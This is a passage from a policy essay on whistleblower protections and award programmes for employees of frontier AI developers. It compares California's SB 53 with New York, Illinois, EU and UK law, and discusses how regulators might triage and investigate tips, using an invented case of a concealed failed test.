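SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to the employee who reported. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An engineer who reports an honest hunch that a test result is missing, without much evidence, has used the channel properly. But if the company identifies and punishes the engineer, section 1107.1 may offer no remedy. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB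 53 does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the sender.

### Violations or dangers

The main choice in designing a whistleblower law is whether to protect only reports of violations or also warnings of danger.

Protecting only reports of lawbreaking makes cases easier to judge, because a court can compare what the company did with what the law required. A company can also work out in advance which reports it must not punish, and employees who merely dislike a product can't claim immunity for every objection. But laws often come after the harm they address. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If releasing the model broke no law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would not have protected an employee who told the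 government about the danger.

Other laws protect such warnings if they concern a "substantial and specific danger". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act applies this standard to government employees, and Illinois applies it to employees generally. The two adjectives are meant to exclude trivial dangers and vague fears. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied the standard to the case of Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that cuts in patrols had led to more accidents on a busy parkway. The court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and accepted that the danger was substantial and specific.

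Under those criteria, an employee who warned that AI might one day escape human control would probably get no protection. An employee who warned that a particular model had broken into five of ten simulated hospital networks, and that the company planned to release it on Monday, would have a much better case. The 2024 open letter contained mostly the first kind of warning, so a danger standard would have done little to protect the letter itself, though it might have protected signatories who took specific evidence to a government agency.

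The draft of California's expert report on frontier AI seemed to recommend protecting reports that a company has broken its own policy, when the conduct is risky but breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, objected that this would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies. For example, a developer could prevent such reports about network intrusion by setting no limit on it.

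Frontier AI laws narrow the gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal by prohibiting more conduct. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach of a framework violates state law, and section 1102.5 automatically applies to an employee who reports it. Section 1102.5 also applies to employees who report that a developer failed to disclose an incident, did not publish a transparency report, or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers this SB 53's major success.

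The effect depends on what the developer has promised, so part of the problem that Bullock and Arnold described remains. If a developer replaces "no more than two networks" with "appropriate safeguards", the law clearly protects fewer reports. The state can limit this only by setting more of the frameworks' content itself.

An employee who discloses an unreported incident needs reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report it, but company reports are confidential. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could encourage developers to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody goes to the Attorney General unnecessarily. An employee who asks whether the company has reported an incident and gets no answer would also have somewhat better grounds to suspect that it hasn't.

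### New York, Illinois, Europe and the United Kingdom

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and self-employed contractors. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to one person is enough under the New York law, whereas SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people.

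New York expects people to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where there is imminent and serious danger or where the whistleblower reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or otherwise conceal the conduct. The concealment exception fits the invented case well, because telling the managers who approved the false summary would give them time to remove the test records.

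Illinois requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer is breaking the law or that its activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Its law covers employees in all industries, but probably not truly independent contractors.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may report attempts to conceal a breach as well as the breach itself. They can go straight to a public authority, and they have the same protection whether they use the AI Office's reporting tool or go to a national authority. The directive protects people who go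 public only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger.

The directive formally protects reports of breaches rather than dangers, but the AI Act's duties are broad. Providers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks, so a danger that the company has noticed and ignored might well be a breach, even if no rule mentions it. According to Ganz and Koch, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive is weaker for American staff because it works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office, but may not find a court able to enforce European protection against a Californian employer.

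UK law protects workers, including many contractors, who make a report they reasonably believe is in the public interest and shows a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or deliberate concealment of either.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | What the employer may not do | What the employee gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Any government agency, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Punish a report or a refusal to break the law, or adopt a policy against reporting | Job back, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
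| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Punish a report, or prevent one by policy or contract | Court orders before trial, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, self-employed contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Managers, then public bodies (with exceptions to this order) | Punish a report or a refusal to take part | Job back, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for the worst conduct |
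| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies, managers | Punish a report or a refusal to break the law | Job back, lost pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the Act and attempts to conceal them | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Punish or threaten a reporter, or make anyone sign away their rights | Remedies set by national law, and the employer must justify its action |

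### Three people with something to report

Suppose an engineer and a contractor both know about the failed intrusion test, and a researcher thinks that a new model will make it much easier for criminals to break into hospital networks. No rule covers the danger that worries the researcher, the framework has no limit that applies, and the company has made no false statement about it.

| Person | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
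| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer who knows of the failed test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor with the same knowledge | Probably not if self-employed, possibly if a staffing firm supplied them | Yes | Probably not if independent | Yes |
| Researcher who fears a danger outside the rules | Probably not | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | Only if ignoring the danger breaches the AI Act |

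The table assumes that each person works in the place named and tells an authority there. The engineer has the strongest case everywhere, because the company has broken its framework and misdescribed the result. In California, the engineer is a covered employee and could use either the general law or SB 53. But if the engineer posted the results online or gave them to a friend at a safety organisation, neither law would apply.

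In California, a contractor's protection depends on how they are employed, which has nothing to do with the violation. Section 1102.5 extends to a "client employer", broadly a business that gets workers from a labour contractor for its ordinary work. A red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) might have protection against the developer if a staffing firm supplied them, but probably not if they invoiced the developer directly. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long time could argue in court that they were really an employee, but few people would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report.

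Outside evaluation organisations also lack clear protection. The general law would stop METR from punishing one of its own employees for reporting a violation at Anthropic, but it would not obviously stop Anthropic from ending METR's access. SB 53 gives evaluation organisations no protection for reporting or for helping with a government investigation.

The researcher's protection depends mostly on location. If two colleagues, one in New York and one in San Francisco, saw the same results, the one in New York could warn a public agency with legal protection, but the one in San Francisco might first have to find a violation. The obvious places to look would be the company's framework and public statements, so a researcher worried about hospitals might end up reporting a misleading sentence in a risk summary. Regulators should therefore consider that a complaint that looks trivial may reflect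 a more serious concern.

### The argument over SB 53

Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. An analysis by the California State Assembly supports the point about eligibility, listing the removal of contractors from the whistleblower sections among the changes to the bill. The same round of amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

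However, existing law already protected Californian employees who reported violations. Months before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold advised that a new law for AI employees would probably be redundant if it only repeated that protection. They wanted it to add something, such as protection for warnings of substantial and specific danger. SB 53 also states that it does not limit the existing protection in section 1102.5, including for employees who aren't "covered", so its narrow definition of a covered employee doesn't reduce protection for anyone who reports a violation.

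Employees who know about hidden noncompliance matter most for detection. They were already protected before SB 53, and the law has added to the violations they can report, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their protection. The word is fair for contractors, whom SB 53's whistleblower sections do not protect, and nearly accurate for people who want to warn about dangers below the catastrophic threshold.

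An employee who reads that SB 53 protects "covered employees" and concludes that they aren't one may never learn about California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 requires developers to notify only covered employees of their rights under its own section. California employers must separately display a notice about the general law, but an engineer who works mostly from home may not see it. A developer that wanted to hear its staff's concerns could send everyone a one-page explanation of both laws, and the Attorney General could publish one at little cost.

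The $10,000 penalty is also a weak deterrent, since it is at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The main deterrent is the whistleblower's own lawsuit, in which damages could include years of lost pay. Such lawsuits help well-paid researchers more than junior staff, whose smaller losses may not justify a long case.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected employees in particular industries, including aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining. According to Wilson and colleagues, 44 states also limit dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific violation of a statute. Since few statutes govern dangerous AI development, AI employees have little certainty that these state limits would protect them.

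The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The researcher who fears attacks on hospitals could then report to the federal government with legal protection in any state.

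In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues report that this version explicitly covers contractors as well as employees. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues welcome all three proposals, though the last only "to an extent". They write that the proposals mostly follow good practice, with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and a ban on contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration.

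A federal right would also need fast enforcement. Aviation employees who suffer retaliation complain first to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, and another three years passed before he gave his deposition. Wilson and colleagues want AI employees to be able to move a case to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, though even that is long compared with the time between new models.

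None of the three proposals had clearly succeeded by early December 2026. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, still listed the passage of Grassley's bill among its campaigns in October. The House and Senate both released versions of the defence bill on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). None of the nine divisions in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a title that mentions AI or whistleblowers, but some of amendment 6115 could still be in one of the defence titles or in the division called "Other Matters". Even if some of it survived, the bill had not become law by 8 December.

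### Where awards exist

The California, New York and Illinois laws described above do not pay for tips, and neither does the EU directive. An employee of an AI company who wants an award has to connect the violation to some other law, usually one about fraud.

The best-known route is the SEC's programme. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 also pointed towards a wider theory. Wilson and colleagues describe it as an allegation that a company misleads investors, and so commits securities fraud, when it fails to keep its public safety commitments. The theory would not apply to a company that had made no such commitments. SB 53 makes it somewhat more useful, because large developers now have to publish commitments that investors can read.

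Suppose the developer in the invented case sold shares while its website reported that the model had passed. If the SEC proved that the false summary misled investors and collected $50 million, the engineer could receive between $5 million and $15 million. The SEC would have to prove that the test result mattered to investors, which is harder than proving that the summary was false. The SEC has also been paying whistleblowers less. It paid them $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep decline from earlier years, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

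The Justice Department started a pilot award programme in 2024. It pays people who report corporate misconduct that the government didn't know about, if they took no part in the crime and their information leads to a forfeiture. A company can usually avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days of receiving an internal complaint, even if the whistleblower reached the department first. Both therefore have a reason to go to the department quickly, and the employee has less reason to report internally and wait. But most violations of SB 53 carry only civil penalties, so a report of one would have to reveal a separate crime to qualify for an award.

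The researcher who fears attacks on hospitals could not earn an award under either programme. Both pay a share of the money that the government collects from a lawbreaker, and in that case no one has broken the law. A legislature that wanted to reward warnings about dangers that break no law would have to pay for them some other way, and decide how much to pay for each one before anyone knew whether it was right.

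## How a report becomes a finding

Awards and legal protection can persuade an employee to report a violation. Someone then has to read the report, decide whether it deserves attention, and find out whether it is true. In the invented case, an engineer knows that the model broke into five simulated networks, that the framework allowed two, and that the public summary says the model passed. The engineer can tell the company, the regulator or both, and the choice affects what evidence the regulator can find.

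### Reporting inside the company

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, and a route to the board for reports about that officer. OpenAI's internal reporting policy from the same month offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and to share reports with their officers and directors. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but the law doesn't forbid them to. In the European Union, organisations with 50 or more staff must have an internal channel, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4.

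Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the channel, independently of executives and the legal team. That would help in the invented case, where managers approved the false summary.

There is some evidence that companies benefit from hearing complaints. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the researchers' 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. When a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4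 percent less in settlements.

Companies that receive more internal reports may get sued less because managers who hear about problems early can fix them. But well-run companies may simply encourage reports and also get sued less. Companies with weaker governance or more signs of manipulated earnings in their accounts used their internal reporting systems less. A regulator should therefore not be reassured when a developer's hotline receives no reports.

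The earlier version also found no evidence that companies with more internal reports had more reports to regulators. More internal reporting may leave fewer violations to detect, but it doesn't seem to make the regulator more likely to learn about those that remain.

### Whether the hotline works

In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested the hotlines of a random sample of 250 large American companies by sending nearly all of them four questions about possible bribery, false accounting, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one fault that made reporting harder, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. One hotline described as anonymous accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then realised it wasn't and used caller ID to ring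 back.

Most companies replied once a question reached them. The published version of *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) found that only about 10 percent failed to respond in time. But the companies gave conflicting answers. The bribery question concerned a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school, and who might later influence planning decisions that affected the company. Of the 46 companies that answered without asking for more information, 52 percent said yes and 47 percent said no. An employee who hears from the compliance office that there is no problem may therefore have received the wrong answer.

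A company can also answer promptly and then do nothing. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, which received more than seven hotline calls over two years about what turned out to be a single theft scheme. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if somebody had properly investigated the first call.

In the 2018 version, 13 percent of companies discouraged anonymous reports. They may have had a good reason, since an investigator can ask a named person for details. But companies with more recent violations were more likely to discourage anonymous reports, and doing so also helps managers who would rather not receive reports.

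Soltes suggests that law enforcement could test hotlines in the same way before giving a company credit for having one. There are so few frontier AI developers that one official could call all their hotlines in a day.

### Warning the people who are hiding the result

If the false summary was an honest mistake, an internal report is the quickest remedy. The company can correct its website within days, and the regulator doesn't have to spend time on it.

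If managers are hiding the result, the same report alerts them to the complaint. A conscientious compliance officer would probably begin by asking the head of the testing team for the records. If that person ordered the omission, they would then have time to move files, agree on a story with colleagues and work out who had complained. Anonymity would help only a little, since just a dozen people know about the test. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the full versions of redacted documents, but doesn't clearly cover raw test results that the company never published.

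The engineer may not know which of these situations they are in. One solution is to tell the regulator before the company, or at the same time, so that the regulator can order the company to preserve its records before anyone deletes them. California law protects reports to either one. In finance, the SEC does not require whistleblowers to report internally, but it may pay them more if they do, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It also reduced eight awards that fiscal year for whistleblowers' unreasonable delay in reporting, partly because evidence becomes harder to obtain with time.

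### Getting the message to the regulator

A regulator that receives an anonymous letter saying "they hid a failed test" can do very little with it. It needs to ask which model and which test, whether the sender saw the score or heard about it, and whether the team later repeated the test. An anonymous mailbox, like the one the EU AI Office offers, lets the regulator ask these questions while the sender's name stays hidden. The answers also help show whether the sender is genuine, since anyone who worked on the test should know how it was run.

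Ganz and Koch also want regulators to meet deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback. They think potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they believe nothing will happen if they report.

Encryption protects a message in transit, but a company that monitors an employee's laptop can still see what the employee writes. Baker and colleagues propose a more secure method, designed for international agreements, where a government might be watching its own engineers. Companies would regularly send the relevant staff to a building that the inspectors had secured, perhaps near the company's offices. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something.

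The visits could also prompt reports from employees who had not planned to make any. Employees could read what the company had declared about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither the company nor the inspectors could see, and tell the inspectors if it was wrong. In the invented case, an engineer who had never read the public summary might see the word "passed" and object.

The company might send impostors or leave out the people who know the most. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check each visitor's publications and whether they know what someone in their stated job should know. Any member of the group could also expose the deception. Visits for all staff would be impractical at a supplier with 100,000 employees, but the teams that build models are much smaller. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini.

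A state regulator could use a modest version. If 40 people from a developer's testing teams each spent 15 minutes with an official every quarter, the visits would take 40 hours a year. None of the AI laws described earlier sets up such visits. The visits would do little to protect a source once the regulator asked for a document that only three people knew about, and Baker and colleagues doubt that they would uncover a secret that a company had carefully limited to loyal staff.

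### Thousands of tips and few awards

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. That is about one award for every 530 tips, which makes the other tips look worthless.

The ratio is misleading. According to the SEC, two people sent over 14,000 of that year's tips and about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 it received the next year. Without those two, the 2024 ratio is closer to one in 230. Awards also come years after the tips, so most of the 47 recipients had sent theirs in earlier years. And a useful tip may earn nothing, because the sanctions are too small or the SEC never collects them. In fiscal 2025, the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and documents and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but it paid no award because it hadn't collected anything.

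The number of whistleblower awards can rise while the number of enforcement actions falls. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards in fiscal 2026, up from 48. The SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 that year, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to read all its tips. With 24,980 tips, each person would have to read about 500 to 830 a year.

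### Sorting

An AI regulator would receive far fewer tips but face the same difficulty. Suppose it receives 200 in a year, and 10 describe real violations. Its staff read each one quickly and pass 80 percent of the true tips and 10 percent of the false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tips received | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Passed to investigators | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Set aside | 2 | 171 | 173 |

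The screen is quite accurate, yet only 8 of the 27 tips that reach investigators, or about 30 percent, are true. False tips were so much more common at the start that the 19 that passed the screen, a tenth of the original number, still outnumber the true ones. The regulator has also set aside two tips about real violations without knowing which two they are.

A second check can remove most of the false tips. If officials ask the 27 senders follow-up questions, and this step keeps 90 percent of the true tips and 20 percent of the false ones, about 11 tips remain, and seven of them are true. But officials can only question senders they can still reach.

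The SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* says its programme looks for "specific, timely and credible information", and these are sensible criteria for AI tips too. A tip that names the model, the date and the folder is easier to check than one that calls the company reckless. Two tips from people who saw different parts of the same event are stronger evidence than two from colleagues who heard the same rumour. Regulators need to judge urgency separately, because a moderately credible warning about a model due for release on Monday may deserve attention before a very credible one about last year's paperwork. California still has to decide much of this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

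Language models could make sorting harder, because anyone can now produce plausible complaints in bulk. If somebody sent the regulator in the example another 1,800 false tips, the first screen would pass 207 tips, of which only 4 percent would be true. Two people have already sent the SEC about half of its tips. A regulator can defend itself by grouping tips by sender and by asking for details that only an insider would know, though someone determined to flood it with tips would still waste its time.

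### From the tip to the document request

The regulator keeps the engineer's tip after sorting the reports. The engineer says that the test took place on 3 March, that the model broke into five networks, and that a manager asked the team in writing to leave the result out. The engineer also says where the results are stored. This isn't proof, since the engineer could be mistaken and a court would want more than an anonymous message, but the regulator now knows what to ask for.

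| What the engineer reports | What the regulator can demand | A possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model broke into five networks | Scores and logs for every intrusion test of that model | The team tested an early version and fixed it before release |
| The public summary says it passed | Drafts of the summary, with dates and comments | The writer opened the wrong file |
| A manager asked the team to omit the result | Messages between the manager and the team | The manager thought the run was faulty and had ordered another |

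The regulator can first check what is already public. The framework does specify two, the summary does include the word "passed", and the release date fits the engineer's account. The regulator can then order the company to preserve its test records, and ask for them.

The regulator can word its request in a way that protects the engineer. If it demanded the results of 3 March, the managers would know that one of a dozen people had talked. It could instead demand all the intrusion tests on the company's last three models, which would produce the same file without pointing so clearly at anyone. This would give the company more work and the regulator more to read, but probably not much more.

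The regulator should also ask for records that the managers may not have thought to remove. The system that assigns jobs to a developer's computers usually logs when each job ran. If the folder for 3 March is empty but the log lists ten intrusion runs that afternoon, the company will have to explain where the results went.

If the results show five networks and the final model was the one tested, the regulator can establish that the company broke its framework and published a false statement. To establish willful concealment, it also needs the manager's messages or testimony from people who received them. By this stage the case may not depend on the engineer, which is better for them because they might otherwise have to testify.

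The same tip could also lead the regulator to clear the company. If the logs show that the team fixed the model and reran the test on 20 March, and that the model then broke into only one network, the summary was true and the engineer had missed the second run.

### The warnings about Madoff

A regulator can receive an excellent tip, open an investigation and still miss the violation. Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy the unusually steady returns of the financier Bernard Madoff. He concluded that the returns were impossible and told the SEC's Boston office in 2000 and again in 2001. In 2005 he sent the agency a memo called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listing about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's claimed strategy would have needed more stock-index options than existed.

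According to a 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general, staff in New York opened an investigation in early 2006, but they had little experience of this kind of fraud and spent much of their time on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser. They were sceptical of Markopolos partly because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. Madoff testified in May 2006 and gave them the number of his account at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. A call to the clearing house would have shown that the shares weren't there, but the staff didn't make one and later closed the case. The fraud continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008. By then, clients had lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in.

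Some of the staff also suspected that Markopolos was after a reward, though his motive had no bearing on whether the shares existed. They may have been right about the motive, since Beri and Baker identify his case as the only one in their sample where money might have been the sole motive.

The staff's worst mistake was to rely on the suspect's answers when someone else held the records. AI developers also leave records with other companies. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider has its own logs of what ran and when, and outside evaluators may have kept copies of earlier results. An AI regulator that receives a good tip should go to these sources early if it has the legal power to.

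### Powers and people

In October 2026, California was already using its power to demand records. Nolan reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents and dangers connected with the company's models. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's incidents had been in the news for months by then, and there is no public evidence that a tip prompted either inquiry.

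The subpoena also shows the limits of demanding records without knowing which ones exist. According to the state, OpenAI answered with public material and redacted messages. A tip could have let the state's lawyers tell a judge which document was missing and who had written it, though it would not have forced the company to hand over more.

Little is public about how many people would handle AI tips. In California, neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published how many staff it assigns to them. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised information each year about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, which should at least show how many reports it reviews. In Europe, the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work ranges from research funding to standards, and only some supervise the most capable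 models.

Expertise may be a bigger constraint than staff numbers. Ganz and Koch argue that any agency receiving AI reports needs its own technical experts or ready access to some. An official who doesn't know how developers run intrusion tests could accept a manager's claim that the run of 3 March was "just a configuration check", much as the SEC's staff accepted Madoff's explanations. A state that can't afford to employ many experts could keep a few outside ones on call, provided they don't also work for the developers.

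### What can go wrong

Reports to a regulator can harm companies and sometimes the public, most obviously by taking confidential information outside the company. A tip could contain a trade secret or a model's instructions for making a weapon, and governments do not always keep such information secure. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on what they found there.

Much of this risk is avoidable because the regulator usually needs to know where a document is before it needs the contents. The engineer can say that the model broke into five networks without explaining how. Baker and colleagues propose that companies and inspectors agree in advance on what whistleblowers may disclose, and that models, data and code be transferred only through technology that keeps them confidential. Officials could read the most dangerous material on the company's premises and take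 away only their conclusions. Employees who want technical advice before they report can use Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, to ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Some risk remains because a frightened employee may send everything they have.

Mistaken and malicious reports are also a problem. In the sorting example, 19 of the 27 tips that reach investigators are false, and some of the companies they accuse will have to pay lawyers to answer questions about things that never happened. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters much less for compliance than how often they succeed, so the regulator should penalise only what it can confirm. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest paying awards only for allegations that somebody has independently confirmed. The SEC can also permanently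 bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. Such bars don't stop people who send bad tips and never ask for money, but a regulator can at least keep its first inquiries small and confidential.

A foreign intelligence service could also pose as a safe place to report. It might set up a website that promises anonymity to worried AI researchers and asks for "evidence" such as model weights or a map of the company's systems. A conscientious employee who distrusts their employer would be an attractive target. Regulators can make this harder by publishing their channels prominently and stating what they will never request. Companies can help by listing the official channels in staff training, so that employees don't have to search the internet for somewhere to report and risk finding the wrong site. The building that Baker and colleagues propose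 would be harder to fake than a website.

The last drawback is less candour at work. Safety research depends on people writing down half-formed worries, and an engineer may hesitate to type "this could get someone killed" if a regulator might read it a year later without the context. Managers may move difficult discussions to phone calls, which would leave less evidence of both honest and dishonest decisions. Subpoenas and lawsuits already create this pressure, and whistleblowing adds to it. Stubben and Welch found that more internal reports were not associated with more external ones. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that companies can invite complaints without more of them reaching the authorities. A regulator can help by treating written disagreement as a sign that people were doing their jobs, and by being suspicious only when records that should exist are missing.
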